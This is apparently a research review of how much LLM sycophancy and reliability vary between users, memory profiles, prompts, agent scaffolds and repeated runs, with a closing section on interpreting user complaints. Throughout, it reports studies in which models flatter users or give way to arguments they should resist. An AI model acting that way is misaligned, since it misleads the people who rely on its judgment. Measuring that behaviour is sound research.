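Short records often can't show which distribution is right, so an evaluator should collect more runs for users whose estimates are high or depend heavily on the assumptions. The extra runs can be the user's later conversations or, if the question is only about stored context, replays of that context. Suppose the user with six out of ten has 50 more conversations and 30 of them are sycophantic. The beta distribution now gives an estimate of 55% and the two-cluster distribution gives 58%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

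## How much has sycophancy been found to vary between users?

Researchers have rarely measured how much sycophancy differs from one real person to the next, though they have often measured how it changes when they alter a user's stated opinion, stored context or route to the model. The closest evidence comes from a replay test with 38 people, but its published results are averages.

### A replay test with 38 people

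Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recruited 38 US college students to use the study's chatbot for two weeks instead of their usual assistant. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each person's requests in one continuous conversation. Participants made between 14 and 277 requests each, with an average of 90. The researchers then asked five models new questions, including each person's context with the question.

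The questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Jain and colleagues chose ten posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and rewrote them so that any student could plausibly have asked them. In one, a traveler with a European visa goes to a hotel during a 17-hour delay and leaves a friend, who has no visa, in the airport. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person asking had done something wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three human graders 81.5% of the time.

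Each model answered with three types of context. One was the person's own two-week conversation. Another was a memory profile, a summary of at most 20 sentences that a language model had distilled from that conversation. The third was a synthetic conversation of the same length, assembled from unrelated chatbot exchanges with no personal details. Each model answered each question three times per context, which gives 1,140 answers for each type of context. It also answered each question 38 times with no context at all. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with "unclear" where the change was not statistically significant:

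| Model | Rate without context | Synthetic conversation | Own conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | unclear | unclear | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | unclear | unclear |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | unclear |

Part of the effect of including a person's own conversation is unrelated to that person. Gemini's sycophancy rate rose by 12 points with people's own conversations and by 9 with synthetic ones, so most of the increase may come from placing a long text before the question. An evaluator who compared only "Ana's context" with "no context" would attribute all 12 points to Ana.

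The result for GPT 5.1 depends somewhat on the analysis. When Jain and colleagues put all the context types into one regression, memory profiles raised the model's rate of sycophancy by about six points, which was statistically significant before any correction for multiple tests.

Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with some contexts, so the researchers had to exclude the conversations of 15 of the 38 people and 21 of the 38 synthetic conversations. The model would have been useless to those 15 people, which is a larger difference between users than any in the table. The length of the text probably caused the gibberish, since synthetic conversations had the same effect.

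### Why a short profile can matter more than a long conversation

In three of the five models, the memory profile raised sycophancy far more than the conversation it came from, even though the profile contained less information. This may be partly because the profile came with instructions to base the answer on the user's personality traits, while the raw conversation did not.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) separates the two explanations by varying the stored material and the instructions independently. Extracted memories produced 2.38 times as much sycophancy as ordinary chat history on a set of science questions and 1.55 times as much on moral questions. Instructions written for a memory system also raised the rate, by factors of 1.84 and 1.31 respectively. Loss of detail does not seem to be the cause, since conversation summaries produced less sycophancy than extracted memories at every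 length tested, and the rate stayed roughly the same across lengths.

Switching memory off also lowers sycophancy, but not to zero. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that five models without memories still failed, on average, about 30% of 200 requests designed to bring out sycophancy. That figure may be too high, because the LLM judge could see the user's stored beliefs even when the model could not, and may have counted accidental agreement with them as sycophancy.

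If Ana has memory switched on and Ben does not, these results give a good reason to expect their underlying rates of sycophancy to differ. They do not show how much Ana's rate would differ from that of another user with memory on.

### How far apart were the 38 people?

The changes in the table are average effects of having a context. An average of 75% for Gemini with memory profiles could mean a rate of 75% for all 38 people, or 50% for half of them and 100% for the rest.

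Jain and colleagues clustered their standard errors by person, which serves the same purpose as the design effect but does not estimate how much sycophancy varies between people. Their appendix gives no individual rates, and they promised participants in the consent form that only aggregate results would become public.

The standard errors still contain a rough answer, because statistical software computes them from the distance between each person's average and the average of that person's group. The regression sorts people into four groups, according to whether they are men and whether they are liberal. The groups have 8, 13, 11 and 6 members. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's average rates within a group, and n the number of people in a group. The last term in the regression compares all four groups, and its standard error is approximately

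SE ≈ σ × √[sum over groups of (n − 1)/n²] ≈ 0.63σ

For Gemini with memory profiles the published standard error is 0.071, so σ is about 11 percentage points. Some of that is luck, since each person's average rests on only 30 answers. The variance that the regression leaves unexplained suggests that luck would contribute a standard deviation of about 6 points. Subtracting the variances leaves √(0.11² − 0.06²), or about 9 points. The same calculation for all five models gives:

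| Model, with memory profiles | Spread of people's averages | Expected from luck | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 points | 7 points | 11 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 points | 6 points | 9 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 11 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9 points | 7 points | 6 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 4 points | 5 points | none detectable |

Chance would rarely produce this much spread in a group of this size for Claude, Gemini and GPT 5.1. Llama's result is borderline. When people's own conversations are used instead of profiles, the spread beyond chance is only 5 or 6 points for Claude, Gemini and GPT 5.1, and GPT 4.1 Mini again shows none.

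Synthetic conversations provide a check on the method because they contain no differences between real users. In four of the five models, their standard errors imply a spread close to what chance would produce, if the no-context rate is treated as exact. Gemini's spread is somewhat larger.

These numbers are estimated from summary statistics and could change by several points if calculated from the individual records. The estimates are based on the assumptions that people vary equally within all four groups and that each person's profile is fixed, although a language model wrote it. If the model happened to write an unusually flattering profile of Ana, that profile would affect all 30 of her answers, and the effect would look like a lasting difference between her and the others. Building several profiles from each person's conversation would show how much of the remainder comes from chance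 differences in how the profiles were written.

An average effect is a poor guide to differences between users. For example, profiles did not clearly change GPT 5.1's average rate of sycophancy, but its rate varied between users almost as much as Gemini's did. Some profiles probably made GPT 5.1 more sycophantic than it was with no profile, and others less.

In the four models where sycophancy varied between users more than chance would explain, the variation corresponds to an intraclass correlation (ρ) of roughly 0.01 to 0.06, smaller than the 0.1 used in earlier examples. But the test gave everyone the same ten questions, so it leaves out any difference that comes from what people ask and how they ask it.

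### Gender, politics and what a model can infer

Jain and colleagues found no significant association between sycophancy and people's gender or political views, but with 38 participants they could rule out only large effects. For Gemini with memory profiles, the increase in sycophancy was 7.6 points smaller among non-liberal men than among other non-liberal participants, with a 95% interval from about 15 points smaller to no difference. A ten-point difference would matter to a company, and the study could easily have missed it. The researchers note that earlier work found less sycophancy toward people whose questions identified them as male. Their own ten questions did not reveal the asker's gender, although most people's contexts did.

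A second part of the study did find a difference between users, as models tailored policy explanations more to people whose politics they could infer. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain a possible US government policy on each of ten topics, once with a participant's conversation in the context and once without. Participants rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. Including the conversation made no clear difference on average. But each one-point increase in how accurately a model described someone's politics went with a rise of 0.20 in the match for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

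A model can treat two people with equally long histories differently because only one history reveals what the person thinks. Someone who mostly asks for help with statistics gives the model few opinions to mirror. When Claude described people's politics, only 45% of those people rated the description as at least somewhat accurate.

Participants also gave different ratings to the two explanations in 48% of pairs. Context may have changed the political slant of a smaller share of answers, because two explanations written without any context would also differ. For example, a model might propose voter identification in one and paper ballots in the other. Participants did not rate pairs written without context, so it is unknown how much of the 48% is due to chance.

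### When a profile fits the question

Synthetic users allow tests that would be impractical with real ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports an experiment with 14 models and 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. The researchers ran every message under 13 conditions, which varied in whether the message came with a one-paragraph profile, whether the profile described the right person, and what conversation came before the message.

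A matching profile placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

A user profile's effect depends on the question asked, so an evaluator who tested a profile only on questions unrelated to the user's concerns might conclude that it was harmless.

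The profile had less effect when a long conversation came between it and the message, adding between 1.8 and 3.9 points instead of 7.0. Conversation that revealed a personality raised agreement by about two points, even when that personality belonged to a different person. A conversation of the same length about mathematics, science and coding lowered agreement by 1.5 points. By contrast, Jain and colleagues found that impersonal conversations raised sycophancy in three of five models, so an evaluator can't assume that long contexts always change sycophancy in the same direction.

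The user's writing style had a larger effect than the profile. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signaled little interest in being corrected, compared with 14.0% of those that invited disagreement. This difference will persist across conversations for users who habitually write in one of these styles.

However, the experiment can't measure the variance between its invented people. Each model answered each message only once per condition. Each person also had only three or four messages, all written for that person, so the effects of person and prompt can't be separated.

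Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, came closer to separating real differences between users from chance. They took 1,000 requests that had produced sycophantic answers and tested each under 20 personalization conditions. Sycophancy appeared with most profiles for 57.8% of the requests and was specific to particular profiles for 5.5%. The other 36.7% gave mixed results.

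The mixed group is hard to interpret without repeated runs of the same request and profile. If a request had a 50% chance of a sycophantic answer no matter who asked, running it once for each of 20 profiles would produce about ten sycophantic answers. The assistant would then appear to be sycophantic toward half the profiles, even though the profile had no effect. The 57.8% is more informative because it points to requests that are risky for almost everyone.

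Wang and colleagues also reversed the preference written in a profile, for example from one option to its rival. The answer switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. The stated preference caused these switches, because everything else about the invented person, including age, job and health, stayed the same.

### When users argue for a side

Users can also state their opinions in the conversation itself. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested this with 13 assistants and 38 topics, in Brazilian Portuguese. In separate five-turn conversations, a language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, played a user who agreed with a claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided. A judge then classified the assistant's final answer as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to answer.

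The researchers called an assistant sycophantic on a topic if it ended up taking the user's side both when the user agreed and when the user disagreed. The median rate was 50% of topics when users asked for the assistant's opinion and 79% when they argued a case without asking for it. When users argued a case, rates ranged from 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 95% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Chance can't explain rates this high. If verdicts were random, an assistant would oppose both users about as often as it sided with both. Most of the assistants never opposed both. Claude Haiku 4.5 did on about a fifth of topics when users argued for their views, which suggests that it pushed back against whatever the user argued.

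Persistence also mattered. Nogueira and colleagues judged the answer at every turn in a sample of 300 conversations. When users asked directly for an opinion, the share of answers that matched the user's side rose from 22% at the first turn to 71% at the fifth. If Ana argues for five turns and Ben accepts the first answer, they could describe the assistant very differently, even if they started with the same opinion and the assistant had no memory of either.

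### How much of a verdict is conversation luck?

Nogueira and colleagues also measured the effect of chance directly by repeating 148 conversations with the same topic, assistant, assigned opinion and simulated user. The verdicts on the original and repeated conversations matched in 117 cases, or 79.1%. The researchers then had eight language models play the user in the same 300 situations. Verdicts from two different simulated users matched about 73% of the time on average.

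In this comparison, the simulated users hold the same opinion but argue for it differently. For example, Claude might play someone who opposes the death penalty, and then GPT-5.4 might play someone with the same view.

Disagreement is the easier quantity to work with. Repeated runs with the same simulated user disagreed 20.9% of the time, and runs with different ones about 27%. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance. The ratio of the two disagreement rates is therefore the share of variance that comes from luck:

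20.9 / 27 ≈ 0.77

With the topic, the assistant and the user's opinion all fixed, about a quarter of the variation in verdicts came from which model played the user (ρ ≈ 0.23). The rest was chance, including some inconsistency in the judge.

Agreement rates make differences look small, so the gap between 79% and 73% understates how much the simulated users differ. In the yes-or-no case, the gap equals the average squared difference between two simulated users' probabilities, so a gap of 0.06 corresponds to a typical difference of √0.06, or about 24 percentage points. For example, one simulated user might win the assistant over 40% of the time in a given situation and another 64%.

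Such differences need not give either user a consistent advantage. If Claude argues better about abortion and GPT-5.4 about taxes, which would be an interaction between user and topic, both could win equally often overall. To look for a consistent difference, Nogueira and colleagues compared how often three simulated users of different ability won an assistant over. On topics where the assistant started out neutral, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83.6% of conversations and Sabiazinho-4, a smaller Brazilian model, in 77.3%. Where the assistant already leaned the other way, they succeeded in 71.0% and 58.6%. Skill in arguing made a difference of about six percentage points in the first case and 12 in the second.

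It is uncertain how much of the variation comes from chance and how much from the user. With 148 repeated pairs, the 95% interval for the 79.1% figure runs from about 73% to 86%. At the lower end, changing the simulated user would add no variation beyond chance, while at the upper end it would account for nearly half of the variation.

The repeat runs may be the more important result for someone reading a single complaint. If the same user had the same argument with the same assistant again, the verdict would change about one time in five. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise assuming an error margin of about 20% for any single verdict and running each combination several times.

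### Apps and developer access

Two users with the same opinions and no saved memories can still encounter different rates of sycophancy if they use the model through different interfaces. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both consumer apps and developer interfaces, and collected 57,000 answers. In the apps, they ran every prompt three times, each in a fresh conversation.

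The apps were generally more sycophantic than the developer interfaces. The researchers measured four behaviors, such as validating the user or softening criticism, and the largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56. An odds ratio of that size would mean, for example, a rate of 20% through the developer interface and 65% in the app. But the apps were not always more sycophantic. In one test, Klem and Peters described each conflict from both people's points of view and counted how often a model told both that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 43% of cases in its app and 82.3% through its developer interface.

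An earlier study that Klem and Peters describe found that GPT-4o gave more overt praise through the developer interface than in ChatGPT, but found practically no difference for GPT-5. An evaluator therefore can't use the same correction for every model to convert developer-interface results into app results. This is a problem for most of the published evidence, because a review cited by Klem and Peters found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies worked mainly through developer interfaces.

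### What simulated users can and can't stand in for

Simulated users work well in experiments because an evaluator can repeat their conversations and change one detail at a time. A real user asked to have the same disagreement with an assistant 20 times would remember the earlier attempts. Only simulation could have produced the 79.1% figure for whole conversations.

The eight language models are much weaker evidence about how widely real users differ. They all followed the same instructions, which included arguing for five turns, whereas many real users would never argue at all. The models could therefore vary much less than people do. They could also vary more in some respects, since their fluency in Portuguese differs in ways that two native speakers' might not.

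Invented profiles state a person's preferences more clearly and consistently than real histories do, and researchers usually write the test questions to touch on those preferences. *From Preference Data to Personalization* notes that its effects are probably larger than those in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues likewise inserted conversations close in subject to the question that followed. Common subjects among Jain and colleagues' real participants, by contrast, included household tasks, personal finance and help with writing.

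The largest effect of a profile, 45 points, came from Jain and colleagues' study with real people, while the synthetic study found an average of 7. The studies differed in too many other ways to show that real profiles have a larger effect. Jain and colleagues asked only about personal conflicts, told the models to use the profile, and counted as sycophantic any answer that didn't suggest the user was at fault. The synthetic study covered facts, moral questions, self-image and other subjects, and counted only agreement that its grader judged unwarranted. A fair comparison would require testing real and invented profiles with the same questions, models, instructions and grader.

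A test can use real contexts and still be unrealistic. Jain and colleagues had two weeks of real conversations from each person, but they measured sycophancy only in answers to questions the researchers supplied. They also built the memory profiles themselves, because companies don't offer their own memory systems through developer interfaces.

### Opinion, context and identity

The logit scale allows a rough comparison between the effect of having a memory profile and the effect of whose profile it is. In Jain and colleagues' test, adding a profile raised Gemini's sycophancy rate from 30% to about 75%, a change of 1.9 in the logit, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 36% to about 69%, a change of 1.4. Among people who all had profiles, the estimated standard deviation was only about 0.5 for either model. Whether Ana has memory switched on would matter about three or four times as much as a typical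 difference between her profile and someone else's.

Users' stated opinions can matter even more, but they affect which side the assistant takes. When a user argues for one side, the assistant often ends up agreeing, and it will also agree with a user who argues the opposite. Both users have a high underlying rate of sycophancy, so the assistant may treat them equally badly even though it gives them opposite answers. Rates differ between users when some argue for a side and others ask open questions.

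There is only weak evidence that a user's identity affects sycophancy, apart from what the user says and what the assistant has stored. The study with real people found no clear effect of gender or politics, and in the synthetic study, giving the assistant the wrong person's profile made little difference. If Ana's assistant really flatters her more than Ben's flatters him, the more likely causes are how she phrases her questions, whether she has memory switched on, and which product she uses.

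## How much has reliability been found to vary between prompts, setups and runs?

Researchers have measured variation in reliability more precisely than variation in sycophancy, because a computer can check thousands of times whether a program works. On programming problems, success depends mostly on the problem and only a little on chance differences between runs, but when people ask for ideas, chance can account for a third or more of the variation.

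### Five attempts at each programming problem

Zhou and colleagues asked 16 models to solve the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each model made five independent attempts at every problem with a detailed prompt and five with a shorter one, all at a temperature of 0.3. LeetCode ran each program against hidden tests and accepted or rejected it. The researchers dropped one problem because some requests for it got no response, which left 99 problems and 15,840 attempts.

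The median intraclass correlation (ρ) among a model's attempts at the same problem was 0.74 under the detailed prompt and 0.77 under the shorter one. Under the detailed prompt, ρ ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo. On average, a model's five attempts either all passed or all failed on 79.7% of the problems.

GPT-4.1 has a ρ of 0.78 and a pass rate of 60%. Its variance components imply that two attempts at the same problem have different outcomes 11% of the time, compared with 48% for attempts at two problems picked at random. If GPT-4.1 solves Ana's problem once, it has a 91% chance of solving it again. If it fails on Ben's, a second attempt succeeds only about 13% of the time. Two users who bring the same problem will therefore usually get the same result, but Ana and Ben could have opposite experiences that persist through many retries because their problems differ.

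How long such a difference lasts depends on which problems the users run next. If 1,000 users each give GPT-4.1 ten problems drawn at random from the same large pool, their success rates will have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. About 78% of that variance will persist if everyone runs the same ten problems again, so the users who did badly will mostly do badly again, but none of it will persist if everyone draws ten new problems. A high ρ between problems creates lasting differences between users only if some users keep bringing harder problems than others.

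The choice of prompt made little difference. For 13 of the 16 models, the pass rate changed by less than 2.5 points between the two prompts, and the largest change was 5.8 points. But the prompts differed only in how much instruction they gave, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that 99 problems are too few to reliably detect effects smaller than about five points.

Some of the measured luck did not come from the models. The judge rejected 7.3% of the programs for running too long, and a borderline program can pass or fail depending on how fast the judge's computer is at the time. But the low temperature probably made luck look small, and so did having few problems of middling difficulty, where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

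### When there is no single right answer

Haase and colleagues asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the request and collected 100 responses from each model to each version. Software rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged these ratings within each response. They also counted the ideas. The variance divided as follows:

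| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

These shares include differences between models, which don't matter when two people use the same one. Excluding the model's share, repeated runs account for about 18% of the remaining variance in originality and 69% of the remaining variance in the number of ideas. So if Ana gets 40 ideas and Ben gets 30 from the same model, chance variation between runs is a more likely reason than their wording, but if Ana's ideas are much more original, her wording is the more likely reason.

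Haase and colleagues suggest that a dissatisfied user might try the same prompt again. This is better advice when the user wants a list of ideas than when GPT-4.1 has just failed to write a program.

Some combinations of model and prompt were unusually good or bad. Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality when told it was the most creative person on the planet, but as low as 11th on other prompts. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second on every prompt. Two users who prompt differently could therefore rank these models in opposite orders, and each could be right for their own prompts.

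The study used only one household object, so the percentages may not apply to other creative work. Haase and colleagues also note that their figure for repeated runs may include variation caused by changes in the providers' servers or model versions. These changes would affect two people differently only if they used the model at different times or reached different servers.

### Typos, stray characters and paraphrases

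Ben may make more typos than Ana when asking the same question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences matter by altering the questions in eight standard benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The researchers introduced typos, split or merged words, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, added personas or emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. In a check of sampled questions, 99.8% of the altered versions kept all the information needed to answer.

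The table gives the average fall in accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points. For each kind of change, it uses whichever alteration did the most harm:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added phrases | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
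| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Picking the most harmful alteration exaggerates the typical effect, for the same reason that the worst of 20 user groups looks worse than it is. Even so, every model lost at least six points to typos and spacing errors. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy, but its average loss across three of the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

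Romanou and colleagues then divided each model's variance in correctness into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. Variance between versions made up about half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. But each model answered each version only once, so this share also includes any chance variation in the answers. The researchers therefore treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

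Chance could account for a large part of the apparent effect of rewording a question. In the small open model discussed earlier, answers differed in correctness about 38% as often when a question was repeated as when it was reworded, so about that share of the differences would have occurred without rewording.

The effect of wording on a user's results can be lasting or temporary. If Ben always types carelessly, his typos lower the underlying rate of correct answers he gets. If he makes typos only when he is in a hurry, they make his results vary from day to day. A benchmark can measure how much typos matter, but measuring how much people's typing habits differ would require records from real users.

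A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Ana and Ben might therefore disagree about which model is better because one of them types more carefully. Some of these rank changes must be due to chance, since small random differences can reorder models with similar scores.

### The same model in different agent software

For people who use a model as an agent, results also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. Hardy and colleagues analyzed 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. The data cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, with each level of reasoning effort counted as a separate model. The table gives some of the estimated standard deviations on the logit scale:

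| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 |
| Task and scaffold in combination | 1.03 |
| Task and model in combination | 0.88 |
| Scaffold | 0.79 |
| Model | 0.78 |
| Model and scaffold in combination | 0.36 |

The largest differences are between benchmarks and between tasks, as in the programming study, but the scaffold matters about as much as the model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a task with a typical scaffold. A scaffold one standard deviation better for that model and task, counting all the components that involve the scaffold, would raise the chance to about 83%. Keeping the scaffold and choosing a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 81%.

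Much of the scaffold's effect is specific to the task. Ana's and Ben's coding tools could run the same model and have the same overall success rate but succeed on different tasks. Ana and Ben wouldn't see this difference if they compared only their overall rates. But if each of them mostly worked on one kind of task, they could form very different opinions of the model.

Hardy and colleagues also calculated how closely two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks, where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers but only 0.15 for one on browsing live websites. The 95% interval for the browsing benchmark ran from almost zero to 0.58, so the true agreement may be much higher than 0.15.

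The other scaffold estimates are uncertain too. The 95% interval for the scaffold's own standard deviation runs from 0.06 to 1.74, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared in only one benchmark. Most benchmarks compared a general-purpose scaffold with one built specially for their tasks. Two commercial coding tools might differ less than those scaffolds do.

### Ten synthetic users, three runs

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) included synthetic users as a factor in *Setoka*. They invented ten people with different personalities, along with about two months of calendars, messages, payments and other records for each. They tested how well assistants answered questions about each person, such as what that person was doing on a particular evening. They combined three language models with five memory systems and with a version that searched the records directly, and ran each of the resulting 18 setups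 three times.

In every setup, the ten users' average scores had a standard deviation below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores varied much more between setups. With one language model, the best memory system scored 0.46 on questions about events, while several others scored about 0.3.

Even the small spread between users is partly luck. Each person had about 420 questions about events. If an assistant had a one-in-three chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.02 between users' scores. Differences between users also can't be separated from differences between questions, because each person's questions are about their own records, which may be easier or harder to search. Real users probably differ more than these ten, though, because the same software generated all ten histories over similar periods, whereas some real people keep careful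 calendars and others keep none.

Between runs, a setup's average score typically changed by only 0.004 on factual questions and 0.007 on questions about events. Averages over thousands of questions are stable even when individual answers vary. If the assistant had an independent one-in-three chance of success on each of the 4,203 questions about events in every run, two runs' averages would still typically differ by only about 0.007. The published averages therefore can't show whether a user who asked the same question twice would get the same answer.

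One setup behaved very differently, scoring 0.03 on questions about events in its first run, then 0.35 and 0.37 in the next two. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low score to an occasional failure of the memory system. The score is an average across ten people, so almost all of them got poor answers in that run. A company that ran the test only once could have mistaken that score for the system's normal performance. A real user whose memory system failed in this way might keep getting poor answers until someone repaired it.

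### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

Luck accounts for 22% of the variance in GPT-4.1's programming results and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas for a plastic bottle. These percentages are shares of different totals, so their ratio doesn't show how much more luck matters for ideas than for programming.

The total variation in results depends partly on how hard the tasks are. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent than GPT-4.1 on the same problems, with two attempts at a problem disagreeing about 8% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-4.1. Yet Gemini had a lower ρ, 0.66 against 0.78. It passed 87% of its attempts, so the problems differed less in difficulty for it. Its total variation was therefore much smaller, so less luck still made up a larger share of it.

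The choice of prompts matters in the same way. Haase and colleagues' ten prompts included some that demanded unusual ideas and others that only changed the phrasing or added spelling errors. These minor changes had little effect on originality. If they had tested only the minor changes, the share due to prompts would have been far below 36% and the share due to luck would have been higher, although the models' behavior would have been the same.

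Temperature has a more direct effect because it controls the amount of random variation. Differences in temperature can distort comparisons even within one study. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, such as whether abortion can be justified. For the open-weight models, they measured random variation at a temperature of 1.0 but the effect of rewording at 0, so the estimates can't show which matters more at either temperature. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used settings that removed random variation, so their measurement of zero is little guide to how much ordinary users would see.

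Studies also differ in how they score an answer. Haase and colleagues averaged the originality of all the ideas in a response, and GPT 5.1 listed more than 150 ideas per response on average. Averaging cancels much of the luck in individual ideas, so someone who read only the first idea would see more variation between runs. Hardy and colleagues worked on the logit scale, where shares of variance differ from those calculated from passes and failures, just as the latent ρ differed from the ordinary ρ earlier.

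Nguyen and Ahmad compared standard deviations instead of variances. For each model and question, they added the standard deviations for luck and rewording, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The result was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations (42%), which they interpret as more noise than signal. If luck and rewording each have a standard deviation of 0.6 and models have one of 1, this method gives a ratio of 1.2. But if the two sources are independent, their variances add, so their combined standard deviation is 0.85 and the ratio is also 0.85. The researchers deliberately chose the higher figure as a cautious limit, but comparing it directly with a variance share from another study would be misleading.

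The variation left over after an analysis can include different things in different studies. It mixes chance with the effect of wording in *Brittlebench*, and with the interaction among task, model and scaffold in the agent study. Zhou and colleagues repeated every combination, but their estimate of chance variation still includes any inconsistency in the judge.

For yes-or-no outcomes, it is safer to compare how often two identical runs disagree. This rate still depends on the tasks and the temperature, but not on how much the other tasks or models in the study differ. It ranged from about 2% to 17% among the 16 models that Zhou and colleagues studied. In the repeated five-turn arguments that Nogueira and colleagues studied, the verdict changed 21% of the time.

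### How much do real users differ in reliability?

None of these studies can show how much reliability differs between users, because none included real users. Their results show that a person's success with a model could depend heavily on the problems they bring, and also on their typing habits and agent software. To estimate the variance between users, researchers would need to know how much these factors differ from person to person and how long they stay the same. A model might be very reliable for some professions and unreliable for others, or most people's mixes of easy and hard requests might be so similar that their underlying success rates hardly differ.

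The studies also don't measure what people do after a failure. Zhou and colleagues gave each model a fresh start on every attempt, but a real user can paste in the error message, explain the problem again or give up. Someone who is good at correcting a model may end up with a working program even when the first attempt fails. Two people with the same problems and the same first answers could then report very different reliability, and scores based only on the first answer wouldn't reflect that difference.

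## What can a collection of user complaints establish?

Companies usually hear about a problem from complaints long before anyone runs a controlled test. Complaints can show that a behavior occurs and suggest where to look for a cause. But they come only from people who noticed something bad and chose to report it, so on their own they can't show how common the behavior is or whether some users really encounter it more than others.

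### How many complaints would luck produce?

A simple model multiplies three numbers:

complaints = users × chance of a bad run × chance of posting about it

Suppose an assistant has a million users, each of whom has ten conversations, with a 20% chance of sycophancy in each conversation. As calculated earlier, 3.3% of users, or about 33,000, would have at least five sycophantic conversations by chance. If 1% of them post about it, there would be about 330 complaints. The posts would describe similar experiences and could all be accurate, even though the assistant treats every user the same way.

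A count of 330 doesn't rule out real differences between users either. If underlying rates varied with a ρ of 0.1, about 9.6% of users would have a bad run, and a 0.34% chance of each of them posting would produce the same 330 complaints. The company would need to know the posting chance to well within a factor of three to tell the two situations apart.

A serious fault can also go unnoticed in the total. Suppose a bug gives 1,000 of the million users an underlying rate of 50%. About 62% of them have a bad run, and 1% of those post, which adds about six complaints. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 18, so an increase of six would not stand out. Only about one complaint in 50 would come from a user with the bug.

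People without a bad run may complain too. If one in 1,000 of these 967,000 users posts after a single irritating answer, that adds 967 complaints, almost three times as many as come from users with bad runs.

### Why complaints can double

Any of the three numbers in the model can double the total:

| Situation | Users | Chance of a bad run | Chance of posting | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
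| Starting point | 1 million | 3.3% | 1% | 330 |
| More users | 2 million | 3.3% | 1% | 660 |
| Publicity | 1 million | 3.3% | 2% | 660 |
| Worse model | 1 million | 6.7% | 1% | 670 |

In the last row, the underlying rate has risen only from 20% to 24%. Because bad runs are rare, even this small rise makes them much more common. Someone who took the doubling to mean that the assistant flatters twice as often would greatly overestimate the change. Small changes also multiply together, so complaints double if the number of users, the frequency of bad runs and the chance of posting each rise by 26%.

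A company can correct for growth by dividing complaints by users. Publicity is harder to correct for, and its effect can be very large. In 2017, New Zealand's public health system moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted the side-effect reports that reached the national monitoring center before and after news stories about patients who blamed the new version. Before any coverage, the center received six reports a month. It received about 26 a month after newspaper stories in early 2018, and 79 a month while television ran the story that northern autumn and winter. In the four months on either side of the television period, it again received about six a month. The switch had happened the year before, so a sudden change in the medicine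 is an unlikely explanation.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice more symptoms and blame the drug for them. Reports alone aren't enough to distinguish this from a greater willingness to report existing symptoms. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month, but reports of dizziness, which they did not mention, also rose, from 0.2 to 7.

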